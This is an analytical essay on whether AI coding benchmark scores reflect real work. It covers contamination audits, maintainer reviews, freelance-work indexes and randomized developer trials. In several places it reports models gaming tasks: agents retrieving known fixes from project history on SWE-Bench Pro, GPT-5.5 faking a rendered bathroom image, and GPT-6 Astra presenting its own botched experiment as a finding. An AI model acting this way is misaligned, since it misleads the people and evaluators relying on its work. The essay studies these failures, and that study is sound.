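*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes an audit by Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. Cursor had an AI agent read the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The agent judged that 63% of the successful attempts on SWE-Bench Pro had retrieved the known fix. When Cursor removed the project history and blocked most internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

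Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of Opus 4.8's score, but it lost only 14 points when it could no longer retrieve them, so it could evidently have solved many of these tasks without copying. Its score without retrieval, 73.0%, is just below the limit of 75–77% implied by OpenAI's audit, so looking up fixes is enough to explain why its original score exceeded that limit. The same explanation may not hold for the 80.3%, which another model scored, because Jain found much smaller effects for some models than for others.

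Other researchers have found the same weakness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes a separate repair that blocked access to the answers, which turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that all four Qwen models tested scored higher when their instructions mentioned the project history. The paper recommends comparing models only after removing the later history, or reporting how exposed they were to it.

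Cursor's results also show how much of a gain can come from this. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.3% with ordinary access and the newer Opus 4.8 scored 91.2%, a gain of 14.8 points. With access restricted, they scored 76.1% and 82.0%, a gain of 6.0 points, which is about 60% smaller. Some of the lost gain may have been legitimate, because the restrictions also kept the models from reading documentation online.

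Exposure to solutions can also change which model ranks first. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from project histories. The Decoder reports that after the firm switched to Datacurve's benchmark, OpenAI's coding tool with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index, passing Anthropic's tool with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

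An audit can therefore show that a gain is partly an artifact of the benchmark, but it can't show how much the newer model adds to real work. The corrected gain of 6 points could be too high, because METR found that maintainers would reject many patches that pass the tests. It could also be too low. Suppose one model can solve 80% of tasks and another can solve all of them, but unfair tests reject a quarter of each model's correct solutions. The models would score 60% and 75%, so a gain of 20 points would look like 15. Measuring the gain in real work requires observing what people get done with each model, but auditors examine only tasks and patches.

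### Training for one kind of task

A model's benchmark score can also rise if its developers train it on other tasks in the same format, even if none come from the benchmark. For SWE-bench, developers often use records of AI agents fixing issues by searching the codebase, editing files, running tests and submitting a patch. A model trained on these records learns what to do at each stage and what form the answer should take. If it used to fail because it lost track of the task or submitted an unusable patch, its pass rate can rise a lot even if its understanding of code improves little.

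Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested whether such gains carry over to other coding tasks. They took seven publicly available models that other groups had trained to fix issues, and compared each with the model it was built from. Three of their four tests used code from Django, which supplies nearly half of SWE-bench Verified. The models had to write a missing function from its description, finish a half-written one, or find and repair a broken one. The fourth test, LiveCodeBench, consists of self-contained programming puzzles. The results for one of the seven, Skywork-SWE, were typical:

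| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.0% | 38.0% |
| Writing a Django function | 64.1% | 68.8% |
| Finishing a Django function | 60.2% | 57.7% |
| Repairing a Django function | 47.4% | 41.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.2% | 27.3% |

All seven trained models had gained between 13 and 33 points on SWE-bench Verified. On the other four tests, they did worse than the original models in 18 of 28 comparisons and better in ten. That doesn't establish that the training did harm, since 28 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly nearly one time in five. But if the training had improved the models' programming in general, most comparisons should have shown an improvement, especially in repairing Django code.

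Shibaev and colleagues then trained two models on each of the Django tasks in turn. Each model improved at the task it had trained on, but in 18 comparisons on other tasks, scores fell in 13 and rose in five. After the smaller model trained on finishing functions, its score on that task rose from 51.0% to 64.1%, but its score on writing functions fell from 52.9% to 19.8% because it had overfitted to one answer format.

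The study has two limits that matter for the newest models. The models had no tools for the Django tasks, although the seven public ones had learned to use them and a firm would normally provide them. The models are also small and old by current standards. Companies train their best models on a much wider range of work, and Shibaev and colleagues agree that stronger generations tend to do better on most coding tasks. The results are a better guide to models that have improved mainly on SWE-bench than to those that have improved on many benchmarks.

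### Tasks from real coding sessions

A company can avoid many of these problems by building a private benchmark from its own work. *REAP* (2026) describes how Meta built one from requests that its developers typed to an AI coding assistant. The benchmark is called Harvest in the current version of the paper and ProdCodeBench in an earlier one. Models are less likely to have seen the answers because Meta's codebase is private and the company can keep replacing old tasks with new ones.

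When developers make requests to a coding assistant, they use internal names without explaining them, refer to earlier changes by number, or ask it to copy a pattern from elsewhere in the code. The issues in SWE-bench come from public projects and are usually more self-contained, because people write them for other developers who may know nothing about the problem. The Centre for Software Excellence cites a Microsoft study that reworded SWE-bench tasks as chat requests and found that public benchmarks overestimated what coding agents could do by more than 50%.

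Meta tested five models three times each on 132 tasks. Average pass rates ranged from 42.9% to 58.2%. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within about a point of each other, too close to rank. The surrounding software also affected pass rates. Giving one model files of notes about the codebase raised its pass rate by 6.4 points when it had only basic tools, but didn't help when it had better tools.

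These tasks are much closer than Django bugs to what Meta's developers ask for, but they don't represent all of it. The researchers started with tens of thousands of code changes and used language models to discard requests that no test could check, including many to investigate a problem or write documentation. They also left out conversations in which the developer went back and forth with the assistant. In a check of 100 requests, the automated filter agreed with two human reviewers 87% of the time, and most of its mistakes were discarding usable tasks.

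Harvest still uses tests to check whether a solution is correct, so a model could pass with a narrow patch that doesn't do what the developer wanted. The researchers expect this to be rare because they kept only tests that exercise the changed code, but acknowledge that ruling it out would take something like code review or a comparison with the developer's own solution.

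## Expert review of work that AI produced

Maintainers may reject a patch that passes its tests, because they also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features unchanged. Some researchers have kept the benchmark tasks but asked maintainers to judge the patches or write the standards for judging them. Others have used experts in the same way to evaluate paid work outside coding.

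### METR's maintainer study

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects behind SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The models' pass rates on these issues were close to their rates on the whole benchmark, so the sample was probably not unusually easy or hard.

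METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change. It asked them to review the code as they normally would, with two exceptions. They couldn't run their projects' usual automated checks, because METR could not keep those working on old versions of the code, so METR told them the changes had passed tests. They also had to overlook missing tests in the changes. This favoured the models, because maintainers often insist on new tests and nobody had asked the models to write any.

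METR counted patches that failed the hidden tests as rejections. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches on 27 issues, and they found only one issue on which the tests had rejected a valid patch. But METR didn't choose these patches at random, and OpenAI's audit suggests that unfair tests are more common than this check found.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written patches, all of which their projects had merged long before, and accepted only 68%. They thought the average human patch was about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of these rejections were probably over finishing touches that reviewers disagree about.

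METR used the 68% acceptance rate for human patches to correct for the reviewers' strictness. Its published results imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23% of all the AI patches, a gap of 35 points. But the maintainers would have rejected some of the AI patches even if they had been as good as the human ones. Dividing the AI acceptance rate by the human one gives 23 / 0.68, or about 34%. The 58% needs no correction because every human patch passes the tests, so the corrected gap is 24 points.

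The correction is uncertain because it rests on 47 patches. The true human acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty. Maintainers may also have recognised code already in their projects and judged it more leniently, which would exaggerate the gap. The gap would disappear only if the human rate were about 40%, roughly the share of test-passing AI patches that the maintainers accepted.

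The corrected gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. With only one or two reviewers per project, we can't tell how much of this variation comes from the code and how much from the reviewers.

Maintainers rejected some patches because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards, and others because they broke something else or didn't fix the issue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches from it that passed without fixing the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. That improvement barely showed in the test results, where 63 of Sonnet 4.5's reviewed patches passed, compared with 60 of Opus 4's.

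### Whether acceptance rose as fast as test scores

METR also fitted straight lines to the five models' results by release date. By these fits, test scores rose by about 28 points a year and corrected acceptance rates by about 18, so about two-thirds of the benchmark gain also appeared in the maintainers' decisions.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two trends runs from about −1 to 20 points a year, so there may be no difference. The estimate also depends heavily on GPT-5, which did well on the tests but had much weaker code quality than the Anthropic models. Because GPT-5 came out late in the period, it lowered the end of the acceptance trend line. When METR kept only models that had been the best available at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell from 9.6 points a year to 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1. Acceptance rose more slowly than test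 scores for Sphinx and pytest, but seemed to rise faster for scikit-learn.

METR calls this weak evidence of a slower trend, but is much more confident that test scores overstate the level of performance. Using the same tasks, it estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both estimates are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length.

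The models wrote each patch in one attempt, without feedback, so METR doesn't conclude that they were incapable of writing acceptable patches. METR also used a single scaffold and tested no models from 2026. Maintainers' standards may change as AI writes more of the code they review.

### FrontierCode

Repeating METR's study for every new model would take a lot of maintainers' time. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which maintainers write down their standards in advance. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, created 150 tasks with maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. The maintainers divided their criteria into blockers, which a change must meet before they would merge it, and lesser points such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted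 score for the criteria it meets.

Programs check some of the criteria. They run hidden tests and can check whether a patch changed files it should have left alone. They can also run the model's own tests on the original, faulty code, where those tests should fail, because a test that passes there wouldn't have caught the fault. A language model judges other criteria, such as style. It can also adapt the hidden tests so that a good solution doesn't fail for using a different function name.

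In one task, a model has to write a helper function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in the project. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the helper for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. Users would see the same text either way, but if a developer later changed where the helper sends its output, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another. Under the maintainer's criteria, this is a blocker, so the patch scores zero.

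Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced harder tasks from more projects, with 43% more blockers. Some of the criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if a request describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related piece of code, the model should fix both. Cognition published scores on the old and new versions:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
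| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |

The newer Claude Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% on version 2.0, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Since failed patches get zero and successful ones get at most full marks, at least 49.1% of its attempts must have met every blocker. Cognition chose the tasks to be hard, so the score doesn't mean that maintainers would merge about half of the model's everyday changes. The choice of tasks also affects the gap between models. In the table, SWE-2 was less than five points behind Opus 5.5 on the old version and more than 21 behind on the new one.

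Lu and colleagues give no human baseline, so we also don't know what a good human contributor would score. METR's experience suggests that it could be well below 100%. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition often found subtle faults in the merged code. Some changes that maintainers accepted might therefore fail FrontierCode's blockers.

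FrontierCode applies maintainers' standards without having a maintainer read each patch. Its tasks are private, as Berndt and colleagues point out, which guards against memorization but stops outsiders from checking the grading. Cognition gives a score of zero to runs it flags for looking up solutions online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which extends expert review to freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and web development. Each project consists of a client's brief, any files the client supplied and the finished work of a paid professional. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's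 work is at least as good.

One client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Claude Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone were carelessly made. Another client supplied a voice recording and wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

The index includes only work that a professional completed and could hand over as files. It excludes finding clients, agreeing on a brief and revising the work after a client's comments. It also excludes work with no fixed product, such as managing a team.

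When the researchers released the index in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Fable 5 reached 15.8% less than eight months later, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic.

Part of the early rise may have come from a better setup for the agents. For the test of Fable 5, the Center ran each agent on a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second AI agent criticised the work and sent it back until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. A firm could set up its agents in the same way, so the higher scores are still relevant to what it could get done, but they don't measure the improvement in the models alone.

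A score of 41.3% may also be closer to professional quality than it looks. If two equally skilled professionals did every project and evaluators compared their work, each would win or tie at least half the time, but neither would reach 100% unless the evaluators called every comparison a tie. So the score to compare with 41.3% is between 50% and 100%. Evaluators could find it by judging a second professional's work on each project, much as METR's maintainers judged human patches.

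The Center also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI agent that opened both versions and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted this judge until its overall acceptance rate matched the human one for four earlier models. It was then far too generous to newer models:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

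For one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to produce a picture of a bathroom from its 3D model. The 3D model was crude, but GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D file. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators did, so it could help someone choose between them, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know how much of the work was good enough to sell.

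This concern applies to FrontierCode too, since a language model does some of its grading. The risk is probably smaller there, because the model reads code and applies narrow criteria that maintainers wrote for each task. Cognition also had the maintainers submit deliberately bad solutions to find weaknesses in the grading.

### Coding scores and freelance scores

Anthropic lists four models with scores on both FrontierCode 2.0 and the Remote Labor Index:

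| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 41.3% |

The two measures rank the models in the same order, which supports the idea that a model with a better coding score will also be better at other computer-based work, including work very different from a coding test.

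However, the size of a model's coding gain poorly predicted the size of its gain on freelance work. Opus 5.5 beats Fable 5.1 by 13.1 points on FrontierCode but by only 3.4 on the Remote Labor Index. Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 by only 3.6 points on FrontierCode but by 20 on the index. A firm that used coding scores to forecast how much more design work it could automate would have been badly wrong in both cases.

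The scores also don't show why the two kinds of performance improved together. Better coding could help directly, because the Center's agents do their freelance projects inside coding tools such as Claude Code. Or the companies may have trained their models separately for coding and for design. Researchers could investigate by training a model further on coding alone and testing it on the freelance projects, as Shibaev and colleagues did with different coding tasks.

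METR's time horizon is even harder to extend to freelance work. In coding, models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer. But the Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the Remote Labor Index stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. An eight-hour time horizon in coding therefore doesn't imply that a model can do most eight-hour projects in other fields.

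### From accepted work to a role

Expert review gives better evidence than tests do that a model completed its tasks properly and could complete similar ones. The Remote Labor Index also shows that some models can do acceptable work in several fields. But these studies don't establish that AI raises output in real work, because they don't compare what people finish with and without it. METR suggests a study that would come closer by timing how long AI agents and people each take to produce a finished patch.

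The research group Epoch AI came closer to testing a role by giving models tasks that its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the results by the standards they apply to staff. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of their work if an employee had submitted it.

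In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A manager who knew little about such experiments might have accepted that finding.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, and none met the standard for employees. But the scores can understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, the average score could stay low while AI takes over more of the work.

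Even a high acceptance rate would leave much of a role untested, because people chose the tasks and set the standards in all these studies. The evaluators for the Remote Labor Index could also compare the AI's work with a professional's finished version, which a firm that had dismissed its professionals wouldn't have. If an AI system did 41 of a design studio's 100 projects to a professional standard, the studio would still need a designer to identify those 41 and redo the rest.

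If reviewers accepted every patch, nobody would need to redo the work, but someone would still have to decide which projects to take on and deal with faults that appear later. METR's maintainers judged each patch by reading it once, without having to maintain the code for a year or explain to users why an update had broken their software.

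## Randomized experiments with working developers

To measure how much more work developers get done with AI, researchers randomly choose which developers may use it, or on which tasks. Expert reviewers can't judge this from a model's patches, only whether a patch is good enough to merge. A person does the job either way, so the experiment estimates how permission to use AI changes the work of someone who checks the AI's code and is free to ignore it.

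### METR's first trial

METR ran a randomized experiment between February and June 2025 in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they already worked on (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers had contributed to these projects for five years on average, and the codebases averaged 1.1 million lines. METR paid them $150 an hour.

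Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. One task was to repair a function that splits text into sentences, because it treated the extra exclamation marks in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as separate sentences. The developer expected to need an hour without AI or 45 minutes with it. The coin toss ruled out AI, and the developer finished in 24 minutes.

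The researchers defined the effect of AI as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI not allowed) − 1

The researchers estimated *S* at +19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, so tasks took longer when developers could use AI. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the estimate corrects for this.

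Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had cut it by 20%. A 20% cut would shorten a task that takes an hour without AI to 48 minutes, but the measured effect would lengthen it to 71 minutes. Outside experts, who knew the trial's design, were further off. Economists predicted a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers judged fairly well which tasks would take longer (their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times), but they misjudged how much difference AI made. That difference is hard to learn from experience because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel faster. In a survey by METR (2026), its own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group, and METR leans towards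 the explanation that its staff knew about this misjudgment.

Screen recordings show where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

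- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add.
- The codebases were large and complex.
- The AI's output was unreliable.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

The trial, which had only 16 developers, was too small to test these causes one by one. People who rely heavily on AI may also have been less likely to join.

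The 19% slowdown is no longer a good measure of how AI affects developers. Both models are long out of date, and Becker and colleagues warned that better models might speed up the same people on the same projects. The trial still matters for arguments from benchmarks because models of the time already had impressive scores on coding benchmarks, yet experienced developers worked more slowly with them on real tasks.

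### The second trial and the tasks developers held back

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when many developers were switching to agents that can carry out a whole task. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust its results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI changed the time per task by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%).

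Both intervals include zero, so these figures alone are compatible with AI making no difference. But METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because the trial lost the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers than before declined to take part, since they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

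An invented example shows how this lowers the estimate. Ten developers have ten tasks each, and every task takes an hour without AI. AI cuts eight of each developer's tasks to 57 minutes and the other two to 15 minutes.

| Tasks in the trial | Time without AI | Time with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100 hours | 81 hours | 19% |
| 92, because four developers hold back their best two | 92 hours | 79 hours | 14% |
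| 80, because all ten developers do | 80 hours | 76 hours | 5% |

When developers refuse to join a trial, it misses all their tasks. Suppose two more developers refuse, and AI would halve the time they spend on every task. The saving across all 12 developers would be 24%, but if four of the other ten also each held back the two tasks where AI would save the most time, the trial would still show 14%.

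However, the bias may be smaller than the developers' accounts suggest. They held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, but developers in the first trial had greatly overestimated how much it would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the published data to check how well these expectations matched the results. AI saved about 12% of the time on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and about 5% on the rest. The expectations were therefore somewhat informative, but the difference was modest. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing, and that AI would have helped these about as much as it helped the most favourable cases in the data. This raised the estimated overall saving from 6% to roughly 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour large savings and doesn't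 offer the figure as a best guess.

Other problems could push the estimate either way. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other. Some were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much more.

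METR could instead randomize by developer, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing, but then even more people might refuse to take part. It has since tried a cheaper method that needs no control group. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of its technical staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimates implied that AI made the seven people about 1.5 to 13 times as fast on those tasks. The researcher who did the analysis treats this as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower, because people use an agent mostly where they think it will help and may use it for things they would never have done by hand.

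### Three companies offer Copilot

Companies can run larger trials than METR because they can give a tool to some of their employees and withhold it from others. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Management Science*) analysed three such experiments. They tested GitHub Copilot in 2022 and 2023, when it suggested the next piece of code as a developer typed. The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week.

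| Company | Experiment | Developers analysed | Change in pull requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 – April 2023 | 1,521 | +27% | 13 points |
| Accenture | July – December 2023 | 316 | +18% | 19 points |
| An unnamed electronics manufacturer | September – October 2023 | 3,030 | +54% | 43 points |
| All three combined | | 4,867 | +26% | 10 points |

The combined estimate has a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%, and only Microsoft's result is distinguishable from zero on its own. The uncertainty is large despite the thousands of developers because their weekly output varies enormously and many didn't use the tool.

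At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and the figure passed 40% only after two more emails five months later. Over the first 29 weeks, developers with access completed about 4% more pull requests than those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adopters made up less than a fifth of the group on average, so if Copilot affected only them, their gain was about 22%. Cui and colleagues make the same kind of correction in their main estimates, and give more weight to the weeks in which adoption differed most between the groups. The 26% is therefore an estimate for people who took up the tool because their employer offered it, and the average gain across all staff offered a tool should be smaller until most of them use it.

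A fourth experiment, also at Accenture, ended when the company laid off 42% of the participants. Its estimate was −39%, with a standard error of 37 points, and including it would lower the combined gain to 21%. Evidence on quality was also mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of code changes after developers adopted Copilot, but at Accenture, the share of builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) that succeeded fell by about 17%.

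The researchers also used Microsoft's records to compare recent hires with longer-serving staff. Pull requests rose by an estimated 39% among developers who had joined more recently and by 13% among the others. The gap could be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in their other two measures of output and when they compared junior with senior staff.

### Whether newer models save more time

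METR's two trials and the company experiments compare work done with AI to work done without it. A benchmark gain compares two models, so the corresponding experiment would randomly assign workers to different models.

METR piloted this design in late 2026. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training a language model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, making them about 1.8 times as fast. Everyone had AI and worked on the same task, so nobody could hold back favourite tasks or object to working without AI. But the task had a single number to improve, as a benchmark does, and success on it may be weak evidence of how much AI helps with work that has a vaguer goal.

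Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, compared many more models, though not on software development. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as revising a report or analysing test results. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Each person got one of 13 language models or no AI. They earned $15 for an acceptable piece of work and $30 if expert graders gave it at least 5 out of 7.

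People with any of the models earned 81% more base pay per minute than those without AI. A model released a year later cut the time per task by a further 8%, or about two minutes. This is direct but not strong evidence that newer models save more time, because the result only just passes the usual significance test (*p* ≈ 0.04). Merali also counted people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so part of the 8% may reflect the difference between having AI and having none.

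The saving also varied by type of task. It was 10.7% a year for analysis and writing, but only 4.8%, indistinguishable from zero, for tasks with several steps in other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Participants had only a chat window, so the model couldn't operate the software for them. The 4.8% figure is therefore a poor guide to current coding agents, which can operate software themselves.

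Merali's results on quality bear more directly on benchmarks. For the analysis and writing tasks, graders also marked answers the models produced alone. Models trained with more computing power did better, and the best averaged more than 6 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for people without AI. People working with AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had. They improved on the weaker models' answers but handed in worse work than the strongest models produced alone. A firm that chose the newest model because of its grades when working alone would have got faster work of the same quality.

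This doesn't happen in every kind of work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators. A tenfold increase in a model's training compute made the translators 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators.

### Why the results differ

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, attributes much of the disagreement to studies measuring productivity in different ways and settings. Some of it is chance, since most of these estimates have wide margins of error. But the trials differ in four ways that would produce different answers even if every estimate were exact.

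The developers differed in how much they already knew. METR's first group had spent years on their projects and slowed down more on the issues they knew best, while at Microsoft the largest gains seem to have gone to newer staff. A suggestion helps a developer who would otherwise have to search for the right function more than it helps the developer who wrote that function.

The tasks differ too. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an early Copilot experiment in which programmers had to write a basic web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. Becker and colleagues give the time saving as 56% and note that the AI's training data probably included a lot of similar code. Few developers spend their days writing small, standard programs from scratch. Developers in METR's trials worked on whatever their projects needed.

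The tools also changed between experiments. Copilot in 2022 completed lines of code, Cursor in early 2025 could edit several files and run commands, and by late 2025 some developers were running several agents at once. The change from +19% to −18% among METR's returning developers is consistent with better tools, but only ten of the original 16 returned, and they worked on different tasks for a third of the pay.

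Finally, the studies measured different outcomes. METR timed tasks that developers had defined before they knew whether they could use AI. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, which a developer can increase by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Cui and colleagues think pull request size stays fairly stable within a company, but a tool that makes small changes easier might alter that.

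Even an honest count can mislead when people change what they work on. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests, at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer goes on splitting the day equally. The output goes from four documents and four pull requests to four documents and eight pull requests. The gain depends on what one measures:

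| Measure | Before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Time to do the old day's work | 8 hours → 6 hours | 33% |
| Value, if it is √(documents × pull requests) | 4 → 5.7 | 41% |
| Time to do the new day's work | 12 hours → 8 hours | 50% |
| Number of pull requests | 4 → 8 | 100% |

METR shows that, for someone who divides their time well, the gain in value lies between the gain on the old work and the gain on the new. Those two gains move further apart as AI speeds up some tasks more than others. If AI made pull requests five times as fast, and they used to take five hours, the gain would be 67% on the old work and 200% on the new. For the developer who held back 20-hour tasks, AI saves 18 hours on such a task only if the developer would otherwise have done it by hand. If it would have stayed undone, the gain is the value of the finished work, which may be much less than that of 18 hours of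 a developer's time.

### No trial removes the worker

All these experiments leave a person in charge of the work, so none tests whether a model could replace that person. Merali's grades for the models' own answers come closest to such a test, and on those tasks the best models did far better than the average participant working alone. But Merali had chosen the tasks, written the instructions and arranged for experts to mark the results, which is much of what a manager or consultant does.

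How well AI works alone can also differ from how much it helps developers. Becker and colleagues reported that developers were slower with AI, but they also had early evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a correct solution for the same projects on their own. The agents typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the projects' style rules, so a developer still had to finish the work.

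A firm might nevertheless employ fewer people because each one works faster. Suppose coding takes up 40% of an engineer's week and AI cuts that time by 18%. Each engineer then saves about 7% of the week, so 13 can do what 14 did before. If the firm has no more software it wants to build, it may lay one off. The other 13 would still have to take on that engineer's share of the design, code review and responsibility for failures.

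## Records of deployed use

Randomized trials of AI tools are often small or out of date, partly because many developers now refuse to work without AI. Records of ordinary work cover far more people, using current tools on tasks they chose themselves. But nobody assigned those tools at random, so researchers have to rule out other reasons why people with a newer tool might produce more or less. Most of these studies compare having an AI tool with not having one. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) instead compared two models, which directly tests whether a benchmark gain carries over to deployment.

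### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export control directive cut off all customers until 1 July, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8 in the meantime. Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, 10.8 points below Fable 5's 80.0%, so these developers moved to a lower-scoring model for reasons unrelated to their work.

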